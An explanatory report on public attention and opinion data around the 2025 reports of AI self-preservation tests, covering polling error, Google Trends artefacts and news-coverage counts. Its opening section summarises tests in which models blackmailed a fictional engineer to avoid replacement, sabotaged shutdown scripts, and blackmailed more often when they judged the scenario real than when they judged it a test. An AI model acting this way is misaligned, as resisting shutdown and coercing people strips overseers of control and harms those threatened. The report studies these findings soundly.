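# Public attention and opinion data around the 2025 AI self-preservation reports

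## The 2025 reports and what a change in public concern would mean

In May and June 2025, two organisations published tests in which artificial intelligence (AI) models acted to avoid replacement or shutdown. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a model that blackmailed a fictional engineer. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, described models that sabotaged the script meant to shut them down. The results made international news within days. The term "self-preservation reports" covers both the tests and the news stories about them.

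Judging whether these reports made the public more worried about AI requires polling data, most of which is American. The answer depends on what counts as worry and on how much a poll result must change before chance is no longer a good explanation.

### What the tests found

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on Thursday 22 May 2025 with a system card, a technical document of about 120 pages on the model's abilities and risks. In one group of tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said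 the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic designed this scenario to draw out the behaviour by leaving the model two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called the extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and did not think its findings amounted to a major new risk.

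Readers who got past the headline learned much of this. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included the forced choice, and Nolan (2025) mentioned a "fictional test" in the summary at the top of the Fortune story *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Both headlines left out these details, as did Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). People who read only the headlines may well have thought the blackmail had really happened.

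Palisade posted its results on X a few days later, and The Irish Times reported them on 26 May in *AI 'ignored shutdown instructions' researchers say* (2025). The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems, warned them that the machine would shut down when they asked for the fourth, and told them to allow it. Out of 100 runs, OpenAI's Codex-mini ignored the instruction 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied. When the researchers left out the request to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 79 times, and Claude and Gemini models also did so in a few runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a later Palisade study, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an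 explicit instruction not to, but the rates varied a good deal with the wording of that instruction and its position in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published on 20 June, extended the blackmail test to 16 models from several companies. In the main version, the model had a goal that clashed with its employer's new direction and faced replacement that same day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o in 15%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone until the researchers added to the prompt. The researchers had tuned the scenario on two Claude models to make the harmful behaviour more likely. None of the models resorted to blackmail when there was no threat and no clash of goals, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Three days later, Fortune ran Nolan's *Leading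 AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

The tests were artificial, but they did not necessarily exaggerate the behaviour. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. The researchers warned that a model's stated reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour.

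Fortune (2026) was still reporting new stories like these in April 2026, so polls from that year reflect more than the original three publications.

### Attention, awareness, concern and priority

People use "public concern" loosely for at least four things that pollsters and researchers measure separately. Attention is what people search for, read or watch, whatever they think of it. Awareness is the share of people who say they have heard of a story or subject. Concern is the share who say AI worries them or will do harm. Priority is how high people rank AI among other issues.

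Attention, awareness, concern and priority can change separately, as they might in a town with an old road bridge. A film crew shoots a car chase on the bridge, and for a week everyone looks it up and watches the clips. Attention rises sharply, but nobody is more worried about the bridge than before. A year later an inspector finds cracks. Most of the town hears about them from neighbours, but few people look for the details and most assume that the council will fix the bridge, so awareness rises without raising concern. Then, in a windy winter, the bridge sways, and people who had known about the cracks for months begin to dread the drive to work. Their concern has risen without any new information. In spring the county announces that it will close the town's only hospital. People dread the bridge as much as ever, but it is no longer the first thing they want the council to deal with, so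 its priority has fallen while their concern is unchanged.

A story about a blackmailing chatbot has an affair, a threat and a villain. As with the car chase, people could easily enjoy it and pass it on without changing their view of AI.

Search data are therefore a risky substitute for polls. *Internet search data and issue salience* (2014) compared weekly Google searches with answers to Gallup's long-running poll question, which asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Searches could substitute for the Gallup answers on fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but did less well on other subjects. AI was not among these four. A jump in searches for AI blackmail would show that people were curious, but any further conclusion would need separate evidence.

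Priority rankings are relative. Good Authority, a politics site, points out that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so an issue can fall in the rankings only because another has risen. Rankings are also an imperfect measure of importance. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared surveys asking for the most important "problem" with surveys asking for the most important "issue". The answers were strikingly similar, and both mostly followed how bad people thought things were. A low rank for AI may therefore only mean that people think little has gone wrong so far, and someone who cares a great deal about how AI turns out could still leave it off the list.

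### How polls measure change

Pollsters track opinion by repeating a question in successive rounds of a survey, called waves. Many now draw their respondents from online panels, which are either probability or opt-in panels. For a probability panel, the pollster picks addresses or phone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone and invites the people at them to join. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who come through advertisements, reward sites or their own sign-up, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

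Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, which were asked the same questions in 2021 and included nearly 30,000 American adults in total. Measured against 28 figures from high-quality government sources, the probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Careless or dishonest respondents seem to account for much of the gap. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability-based panels. Such respondents are a particular worry when measuring awareness, because they inflate the share of people who answer yes to "have you heard of this?"

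Panel bias is less of a problem for measuring change. If a panel overstates concern by five points in both April and July, the difference between the two waves is still correct. But this depends on the error staying the same, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did.

Even a perfectly drawn sample misses the true figure a little by luck, and the margin of error describes how much. A margin of 3 points at the usual 95% level means that if pollsters ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the truth. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the margin is

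1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 respondents and opinion evenly split, the margin of error is 3.1 points, the familiar "plus or minus 3" of ABC News' *Sampling Error*. The margin is much larger for small groups, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts it at 8 points for a subgroup of 160. It doesn't include errors from question wording or from people the survey never reaches. AAPOR (2015), the American pollsters' professional association, considers it appropriate only for probability samples, so it is a rough guide at best for an opt-in poll.

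A comparison between two polls contains the luck of both, and so needs a wider margin than either:

margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* gives a test that divides the difference by that square root. If the result is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation. When the two margins are equal, the margin of the difference is 1.41 times either one, so two polls of 1,000 people need a gap of about 4.4 points to pass.

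The 2007 revision of Franklin's *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (2002) adds a real example. President George W. Bush's approval was 36% in one January 2007 poll and 32% in another three weeks later, each with about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.1 points. Using the exact shares, Franklin calculated a margin of 4.15 points for the change between the polls. The 4-point drop was slightly smaller than that, though a reader who compared it with the printed 3.1-point margin would have called it real.

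Poynter, a journalism school, offers a rule of thumb for comparing two polls. A difference smaller than either poll's margin of error is probably noise, and one more than 1.5 times both margins is almost always significant. For anything in between, readers need to calculate the significance.

One statistically significant change is weak evidence if someone has looked at many questions. About one comparison in twenty will be significant at the 95% level by chance alone, and AI surveys often contain dozens of items. Pew Research Center therefore trusts a series of polls that all move in the same direction more than any single pair, even when each change in the series is smaller than the margin of error.

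### What the claim requires

Anyone who claims that the self-preservation reports raised concern first needs measures of concern from before and after 22 May 2025 that use the same wording. Small changes to a question can move answers more than events do. Americans rarely name the environment when pollsters ask for the most important problem facing the country today, but *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern about global warming with a new version of that question. The AI data have a similar problem, because YouGov, a polling company with a large opt-in panel, changed how it asks about the most important issue in June 2025, the same month as Anthropic's second study. Respondents used to rate each issue separately and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then, they have picked from a full list. Any jump in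 that series between May and June could come from the new format.

The shift must also be larger than chance would produce, which is hard to achieve because only some people heard the story. Suppose a quarter of adults heard it and nobody else changed their mind. Concern within that quarter would have to rise by nearly 18 points to raise concern across the whole population by 4.4 points. With 5,000 people in each poll, the margin for the change falls to about 2 points, but concern among those who heard the story would still have to rise by about 8. Most pollsters would probably agree that a single news story seldom shifts opinion that much, so a flat result from two ordinary polls is only weak evidence that the reports had no effect.

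A rise in concern after the reports could be the continuation of an earlier trend. If concern had been climbing by a point a month since the previous summer, that trend alone would predict a three-point rise between April and July 2025, and only a larger rise could be evidence that the reports increased concern. Checking this requires several survey waves from before the reports, all of which used the same question.

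Other possible causes of a change in public concern are harder to account for. Google had presented new AI features two days before Anthropic's release, and plenty of other AI news followed that summer. Axios's article on the system card also reported that Anthropic had put the new model in a higher risk class, largely over concerns about nuclear and biological weapons, so a reader who came away more worried may have been thinking of the weapons.

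Polls taken days rather than months apart help, because fewer other events happen between them. Pollsters can also compare people who heard the story with people who did not, although those who follow AI news probably differed from the rest to begin with. Researchers can remove that difference by randomly choosing which participants read the story, then asking everyone the same questions. Such an experiment can establish whether reading the story raises concern, but its participants are given the story, while people in 2025 had to come across it on their own.

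## Search-interest data

Google Trends, a free tool that charts how popular a search term has been since 2004, is the easiest place to look for attention to the self-preservation reports. It has data from before 22 May 2025 for any reasonably common term, so nobody had to plan ahead to measure earlier interest. It also covers many people, since Google handles more than 90% of the world's internet searches, according to Moon and Barlev's (2026) tutorial on search data for psychologists.

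Two people who looked up AI terms on Google Trends in the summer of 2025 saw striking rises and posted about them online. One attributed most of the rise to a single event. It is unclear whether the charts reflected public attention, because of how Google calculates the index.

### How Google makes the index

Google Trends starts with a sample of searches because Google receives billions a day and, according to the Trends help page, processing them all would take too long. *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* (Silk, 2025), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, puts the random sample at about 10% of searches in the chosen place and period.

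Google then calculates the share of sampled searches from each place and period that contain the term. Without this step, the places with the most searches would always rank highest.

Google then finds the highest share in the chart and sets it to 100. Every other point becomes a percentage of that peak, rounded to a whole number. If s is the number of searches for the term at one point and N is the number of searches for anything, then

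index = 100 × (s / N) ÷ (highest s / N in the chart)

Google also removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, and shows a zero wherever the number of people searching for the term falls below an undisclosed cut-off. A zero therefore means the figure is missing. A tiny share above the cut-off appears as "<1".

Google Trends scores a term by its share of all searches, relative to the term's peak, so a reader cannot tell from the chart whether dozens of people searched for it or tens of thousands. Suppose that 30 people search for a name on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and that Google handles the same total number of searches on both days. Tuesday has the higher share and scores 100, while Monday scores 75 because its share is three quarters of Tuesday's. These numbers come from *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025), a Startup Daily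 article by Jacques Raubenheimer, a biostatistician at the University of Sydney. The chart would look the same with 30,000 and 40,000 searches.

The other two steps can also mislead. If Google handled twice as many searches in total on Tuesday as on Monday, Tuesday's share would be lower. Monday would score 100 and Tuesday 67, even though more people searched for the name on Tuesday. If the daily total stayed the same but 400 people searched for the name on Wednesday, Wednesday would become the new 100. Tuesday would drop to 10 and Monday to 8, even though the number of searches for the name on those two days had not changed.

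Google Trends gives daily figures for periods of up to 270 days, weekly figures for up to five years, and monthly figures for anything longer. A standard chart going back to 2004 can therefore show that searches for a term reached a record, but not on which day.

### Rare terms

The same query can return different numbers on different days because Google keeps drawing new samples. Moon and Barlev say it draws one each day, while Silk says it draws one for every query. The differences hardly matter for popular terms. Moon and Barlev retrieved a set of queries on six days and measured how well the results agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros and fell to 0.73 when up to 10% of the points were zeros. It was 0.06 when more than half were zeros, which makes those series useless. Daily figures were less reliable than weekly ones, and figures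 for small places were less reliable than those for large places.

People have drawn unfounded conclusions from search data on rare terms. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, social media users found spikes in searches for one attacker's name, apparently from Tel Aviv and from before the attack, and took them as proof of a plot. Hardly anyone had been searching for the name, so a small fluctuation in the sample could appear as a peak of 100. Raubenheimer told Silk that a line of zeros with a sudden spike "is probably not to be trusted".

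Some of the fluctuation in the data is deliberate, because Google adds or removes small variations to protect users' privacy, a company spokesperson told Silk. Google's help page did not mention this in April 2026, but by July it had a passage explaining that the noise is always present and is most noticeable on terms with little or no search interest, where the chart may reflect noise rather than searches. Google describes the fluctuations as small and random. They could easily produce a false spike, but they are a poor explanation for a rise that lasts for weeks.

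### The plateau of June to August 2025

The first of the two online posts reported that interest in the search terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high through 1 August, and fell back to its earlier trend of steady growth on 2 August. The poster asked what could have caused this.

The self-preservation reports are an obvious candidate, but the dates fit badly.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from the jump |
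|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and its system card | −14 |
| 26 May | The Irish Times reports Palisade's shutdown tests | −10 |
| 5 June | Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jump | 0 |
| 20 June | Anthropic publishes *Agentic Misalignment* | 15 |
| 8 July | The chatbot Grok calls itself "MechaHitler" | 33 |
| 23 July | The Trump administration publishes its AI plan | 48 |
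| 2 August | Searches fall back to trend | 58 |

Axios reported the blackmail story on 23 May, so people prompted by the first headlines would have searched nearly two weeks before the jump. A late jump is possible if a story spreads slowly or a big programme picks it up again, but in the second case the rise should follow the new coverage. Anthropic's June study cannot have caused the jump, which came 15 days earlier. If the first round of blackmail headlines had brought in new searchers, a second round should have done the same, but the post described no further increase around 23 June, when Fortune (2025) covered the study.

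The curve also has the wrong shape for searches prompted by an event, which usually rise sharply and then fall. Moon and Barlev show American searches about sore eyes over five years, with one large spike in the week of the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024. Wikipedia page views follow a similar pattern. Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026) charts daily views for 2025's most popular biographies, and almost all of them have a marked peak around a news event.

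Google's Trending Now list, which shows searches that have suddenly risen well above the level Google predicted, gives a rough measure of how long such surges last. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) collected these lists for over a year and found that the median surge lasted 3.3 hours and the longest 47.8 hours. These durations are not fully comparable with the plateau, because Google decides when a surge is over, and its predictions might adjust to a term that stays high for weeks. Still, 58 days at a raised level followed by an overnight return to trend is very different from the usual response to news. If the reports had frightened people into reading about AI risk, they probably would not all have stopped on the same Saturday in August.

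One person who replied to the post suggested instead that people invited to a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems might have looked it up on Google. But the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and ran for six weeks, while the plateau lasted for more than eight. A consultation aimed at selected stakeholders would also probably not produce many searches.

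Some of the searches counted under "AI risk" and "AI safety" may have little to do with whether a chatbot might blackmail someone. Unless the user puts the term in quotation marks, Google Trends counts every search that contains both words, in any order and with other words between them. The count for "AI risk" would include a bank employee's search for AI software to manage credit risk, and the count for "AI safety" would include a factory manager's search for the price of AI cameras for workplace safety.

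### The claim about Grok

The second post's author reported that Google search interest in AI risk had reached an all-time high in July, and saw the "MechaHitler" episode as something of a warning shot. The author noted that President Trump's AI plan had come out "on the same day", but that comparisons suggested Grok accounted for about 70% of the peak.

The two events happened 15 days apart. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced its antisemitic posts on 8 July, and the plan appeared on 23 July. Evans (2025), a weekly technology newsletter, led its 27 July issue with news of the plan. Perhaps the author meant that the plan came out on the day of the peak, in which case the peak came two weeks after the episode that supposedly caused most of it. The mistake may instead come from the chart. Identifying an all-time record requires a chart that goes back to 2004, which has one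 point per month, so both events fall in the same point.

The post does not explain how its author arrived at 70%. The most natural comparison would be between searches for Grok and searches for the plan. A 70 to 30 split between these would show which event people looked up more, but not why anyone searched for AI risk. To infer the reason from the split, we would have to assume that people who looked up Grok were exactly as likely to then search for AI risk as people who looked up the plan, and that nothing else led anyone to search for it.

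Something besides Grok and the plan was clearly raising search interest, because the July peak falls within a plateau that began on 5 June. Whatever raised the index in early June was still keeping it high when the Grok episode began a month later. If, for illustration, the index stood at 80 on 7 July and 100 at its peak, Grok and the plan together could explain at most 20 of those 100 points. For them to explain 70%, the index would have to have been at 30 or less just before the episode, but it had already been high for a month.

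A record high is also less impressive in a series that keeps growing, because new highs will come regularly with or without a scandal. The first post described steady growth outside the plateau, and people had many ordinary reasons to search for AI terms more often. John Hartley, quoted in TheZvi's *AI #125*, reported survey results showing that the use of language models at work rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 45.6% in June 2025.

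Grok may well have led some people to search for AI risk. Showing this would require daily figures for early July, with a rise from a stable level starting on 8 or 9 July. The post's author also wondered whether new Chinese AI rules had contributed, since people in China reach Google through VPNs, but searches for the Chinese phrase were close to zero.

### Automated searches and data faults

A line that jumps, stays flat and then drops looks more like automated searches that someone started and stopped than like searches by many people. It could also reflect an error in how Google produced the figures. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

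Google acknowledges that Trends data can include automated searches. In the April 2026 version of its help page, Google said it left some of them in because removing them would show the people behind them that they had been detected, making it harder to keep such searches out of its other products. By July, Google was instead saying that it filters out the "vast majority" of irregular activity and that exceptions are "very rare", though it still warned that the data are not "a perfect mirror of search activity". The new wording may reflect better filters or only a change in how Google describes them. It was written a year after the plateau, so it does not establish how good the filters were in June 2025.

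A modest number of automated searches could distort the figures for a term like "AI risk" without visibly affecting those for "weather". Google removes repeated searches by one person, so a simple script on one computer would probably not be enough. The searches would have to come from many addresses.

Disguised traffic of this kind also reached Wikipedia that spring. In May 2025 the foundation that runs the site noticed unusually heavy traffic that seemed human and came mostly from Brazil, and it updated its bot detection as a result, according to a 404 Media article quoted by FlowingData (2025). This makes automated Google searches a little more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone was automating searches about AI risk.

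Assertive Media's *Could Query Fan Outs Impact Google Trends Demand Data* suggests that Trends data may include searches made by AI products. Google's AI Mode breaks a user's question into many smaller searches and runs them at once, with an average of 9 to 11 per question in research the marketing agency cites. The agency's evidence is that the line for "seo" (search engine optimisation, its own trade) rose almost vertically in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of slow movement. Google states that it excludes AI Mode's internal searches, though that exclusion would not cover another company's AI agent using an ordinary browser. A more basic problem with this explanation for the plateau is that AI products did not become less popular on 2 August 2025, so their searches should have kept the line up.

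Faults in Google Trends are well documented. On 6 November 2023, Moon and Barlev noticed that nearly every term they looked at had either spiked or collapsed worldwide on 30 October. When they repeated the queries on later days, the anomaly was gone. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* reports a similar episode in mid-October 2025, when unrelated keywords, from consumer brands to new technologies, surged at the same time and in the same shape. TickerTrends sells search data to investors and was advertising its own correction, so independent confirmation would be useful. Both anomalies were brief, unlike the plateau.

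Some distortions have lasted longer. Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025), in *Setting trends with google*, found a sudden shift at the end of 2016 in the figures for organ donation, in Germany and worldwide, that they could not explain. Moon and Barlev found that interest in psychological stress dipped around the same time and recovered only towards the end of 2018. Both sets of figures came from "topics", Google's own groupings of related searches, and the plain search terms did not move in the same way. The posts about AI risk seem to have used plain search terms, so the same fault is unlikely to be responsible, but these cases show that Google's figures can stay at the wrong level for a long time and then recover.

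Google marks some changes to its data collection on the charts, for example at the start of 2016, 2017 and 2022, but Springer and colleagues complain that it does not clearly document what it changed. None of those dates is near June 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Stalled With Four Hour Filter* (2025) reports a fault on 12 August 2025, ten days after the plateau ended. But that fault affected regional lists of what had trended over the past four hours, and longer periods seemed to work normally.

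If a general fault caused the plateau, searches for common words unrelated to AI should also have jumped on 5 June and dropped on 2 August. If only the AI terms moved, a plateau without weekend dips would point to software, because much of the interest in "AI risk" is professional and people probably search for it less on weekends. If the plateau no longer appears in a chart of the same months made today, it was probably an error that Google has since corrected.

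### A better test

"AI risk" was a poor term for measuring attention to the self-preservation reports, even if every search was genuine. People who had just read about a blackmailing AI would more likely type "claude blackmail", "anthropic blackmail" or "AI refuses to shut down". Hardly anyone had a reason to search for these phrases before 22 May 2025, so a rise would be easy to interpret. But such searches may be too rare to clear Google's cut-off. It helps to join the phrases with a plus sign, which makes Google Trends count searches that match any of them. Using weekly figures for the whole United States also helps, but makes the dates less exact.

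Search interest in even a specific term can change for a trivial reason. Google's figures for boredom in the UK normally follow what people tell YouGov about being bored, but on 5 June 2023 they rose to more than ten standard deviations above the average. Moon and Barlev used the list of related searches that Google displays under each chart to trace the spike to Wordle, the *New York Times* word puzzle, whose answer that day was "ennui". That list is a good first check for anyone studying the 2025 plateau.

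Comparison terms would give the numbers a scale. Google suggests comparing a term with something common, such as a food, a celebrity or the weather. "Weather" may be too popular to use here, because rounding could reduce the other terms to "<1". Springer and colleagues instead compare a rarely searched term with a moderately popular one, and that one with a very popular one, until they can express the result as a share of the 2020 peak for "Coronavirus". A general AI term such as "ChatGPT" would also help in studying the reports. If searches for "AI risk" and "ChatGPT" rose together, the cause was probably broader than the blackmail story.

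Anyone running the test should also repeat each query on several days and average the results, as Springer and colleagues recommend. As with polls with dozens of questions, it is important to choose the dates and phrases before looking at the results.

An index that combines many search terms depends less on any single phrase. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) builds one from monthly American searches for 20 AI terms. To check the index, the paper compares it with the share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and reports a correlation of 0.57, but this is based on only three points in time. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 61% of the time, so the figure is almost no evidence that the index tracks awareness. Monthly data would also combine the jump of 5 June and the study of 20 June into one data point.

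Researchers using the Trending Now lists don't have to choose search terms, because Google's system picks out whatever is surging. Google keeps the lists for only seven days, but an archive built by Urman and colleagues covers 125 countries from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026 and contains more than 7.6 million surges. Each entry has a start time, usually an end time, an approximate number of searches and the exact phrases people typed. About 14 days are missing, mostly in September 2025, so May to August should be nearly complete.

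No one seems to have published a search of the American entries for "blackmail", "Anthropic" or "Claude" in the days after 22 May and 20 June, though anyone could run one. A match would give the hour at which interest took off and a rough count of searches, which the ordinary index does not. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence, because a story can attract a small, steady readership for a week without surging, and many people read the news without searching for anything. Still, the American list has 175,143 entries, most of them presumably about minor topics, so a story missing from it cannot have prompted very many people to search at once.

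*The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) offers a similar collection built from Google's annual "Year in Search" lists. Using these lists also doesn't require choosing search terms, but a news story would need very high search interest to make a list covering a whole year, and the list would not show in which week people were interested.

Wikipedia page views are the best check independent of Google, because they count actual visits. Daily figures are public for every article. If readers of the blackmail story wanted to know more, views of the English articles on Anthropic, Claude and AI safety should have risen within a day or two of 22 May. If the plateau came from large numbers of real people searching, some of them should have visited Wikipedia between 5 June and 1 August. No rise in page views over that period would strengthen the case for automated searches or a fault, but would not prove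 either, since many people now get their answer from an AI summary and never click through.

Bots also inflate Wikipedia's page views. They produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, and the site's counts exclude only the bots it recognises. After the Wikimedia Foundation improved its detection, it found that human views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. An article whose human views held steady over that year therefore drew a larger share of the site's human views, which a researcher comparing raw counts would miss.

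Dividing by the views of other articles avoids this problem. Poleg's *AI Ate the Future* tracks a fixed set of 20 Wikipedia articles on future-related topics and calculates the artificial intelligence article's share of their combined views. That share rose from 28.4% in 2019 to 41.0% in 2025. Yearly totals cannot show whether anything happened in the last week of May, but the same calculation with daily views could.

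## News coverage and how many people it reached

Most people who heard about the blackmailing AI probably never searched for it, but saw a headline or a clip or heard about it from a friend. Polls about what people have heard and counts of news stories can capture some of this exposure. Both exist for AI in general in 2025, but nobody seems to have published either for the self-preservation reports.

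### Total AI coverage in 2025

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of AI in the news, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, around major AI developments, and declined gradually in the middle of 2025, when the self-preservation reports came out.

A story can be prominent while total coverage falls, because the total depends mostly on other stories. The study's sample averages about 1,700 headlines a month. If the blackmail story added 50 headlines in June while other AI headlines fell by 150, the total would drop by 100 in the month the story peaked. Much of the coverage in the study was about companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, and two of its five main themes were stocks and market growth. A drop in coverage of Nvidia could easily hide a rise in coverage of Anthropic.

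The study classed 18.3% of the headlines as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. The negative share is about 1,050 headlines in a year, or 20 a week, covering deepfakes, job losses and every other AI worry. Blackmail headlines were therefore probably a small part of the sample, unless the study classed many of them as neutral. It could have done so with headlines as neutrally worded as Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), which appeared the morning after the release.

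Articles can be less positive than their headlines. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American daily newspapers, found that their AI coverage was generally cautious, and more positive only when developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The papers also gave more weight to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation about the future.

### How counting choices change the answer

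*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures the share of all *Wall Street Journal* articles that concern AI risk. That share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest increase after 2022. This gives a very different impression of 2025 from the headline study, but both findings can be right. The headline study counts all AI news by month, while the *Journal* figure covers only AI risk in one business newspaper, by year.

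The choice of search terms is the first thing that can change a count of news articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 40 terms, 31 from common phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and nine from articles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The list includes "ChatGPT" but neither "Claude" nor "Anthropic", so a search would find an article about the blackmail test only if the article also used a general term such as "artificial intelligence". Most such articles probably did. The list also includes "virtual reality" and "facial recognition", so the total would rise and fall with coverage of subjects that have little to do with chatbots.

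The choice of news outlets can matter even more. Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a free database that monitors online news around the world, for their terms and got 921,057 links from six countries. To remove news aggregators and press-release services, they kept only outlets on a list from Media Cloud, an open archive of news sources, which left 178,172 links. Their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these articles, because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up. GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised the negative effects, which left 12,385 articles.

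The first number is 74 times the last, and most of the reduction was unrelated to the articles' subject matter. The GDELT total includes many press releases and copies, and counting only the articles with retrievable text omits much of the paywalled press.

Republished copies are a particular problem when counting coverage of a story like this one. Suppose a news agency writes an article about the blackmail test, 150 websites republish it, and 20 newspapers write their own. That makes 171 articles with copies and 21 without. The total with copies is better for estimating how many people could have seen the story, because each website has its own readers, but the total without copies is better for judging how many newsrooms thought it was worth a reporter's time.

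Finally, coverage can be measured as a number of articles or as a share of a larger total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses news articles to track AI incidents and hazards. According to its website, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue that the media were becoming more alarmed about AI or less.

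The share of all news is probably the most useful of these measures for studying public concern, since AI stories compete for people's time with stories about wars, elections and sport as well as with each other. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires counting everything an outlet published.

### Which AI risks the news covers

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the negative effects described in their 12,385 articles into seven kinds of risk, based on a classification from the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-4o's labels closely matched the researchers' own on a test set of 300. For four of these kinds of risk, the table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article can mention several.

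| Country | Articles | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse by bad actors | Discrimination and toxic content | AI safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37 | 38 | 21 | 19 |
| India | 1,255 | 29 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| Australia | 561 | 35 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Israel | 266 | 25 | 35 | 26 | 21 |
| South Africa | 206 | 45 | 33 | 24 | 18 |

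The blackmail and shutdown tests belong in the last column, which includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. That column also includes AI that works badly, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers, so the share of articles about AI resisting its users must be well below 20%. If someone repeats the exercise with 2025 articles, a careless classifier could file the Claude story under misuse, because that category's definition mentions blackmail, meaning blackmail by people who use AI.

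The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets wrote less about social, economic and environmental harm than left-wing ones (26% of articles versus 37%) and more about misuse (43% versus 36%) and discrimination (36% versus 25%). Both sides often expressed concern about the other's politics, with right-wing outlets worrying about governments making AI "woke" and left-wing ones about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

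On AI safety, the examples from left-wing outlets were about systems that lacked ability or had weak safeguards, while those from right-wing outlets were about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. If that difference lasted into 2025, readers of right-wing news were more likely to have already encountered the idea behind the blackmail story. But the sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024, so it is only a baseline for later coverage.

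### Counting the blackmail and shutdown stories

There seems to be no published count of the blackmail or shutdown stories from GDELT, Media Cloud or the OECD's monitor. The monitor's entry on them, OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), is dated 27 May. It covers the Anthropic and Palisade tests together and classes them as a hazard because no harm had occurred. The monitor groups articles about the same event, so a count could reasonably start from its list.

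The AI Incident Database is less suitable. It includes individual articles, such as HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), but it is designed to document failures rather than collect all the coverage of each one. When Allaham and colleagues used it for their search terms, they found 2,724 articles for 529 incidents, or about five per incident.

A proper count would not be difficult. A researcher could search GDELT or Media Cloud for articles from 22 May to the end of July 2025 that contain "blackmail" and either "Anthropic" or "Claude", remove duplicates, and divide by the total number of articles from the same outlets. For the shutdown tests, "Palisade Research" would be a better search term than "shutdown", which in American news usually refers to a lapse in government funding.

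Without a count, the evidence on the early coverage is anecdotal. Five days after the release, Goldman (2025) wrote in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that people in her network were calling the results "scary" and "crazy". She also described a backlash on social media, but much of it was about a different test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical behaviour. She quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need such information are specialists like him, "a minority in the world". The loudest early reactions may have come from the same minority, who were not typical of the people pollsters interview.

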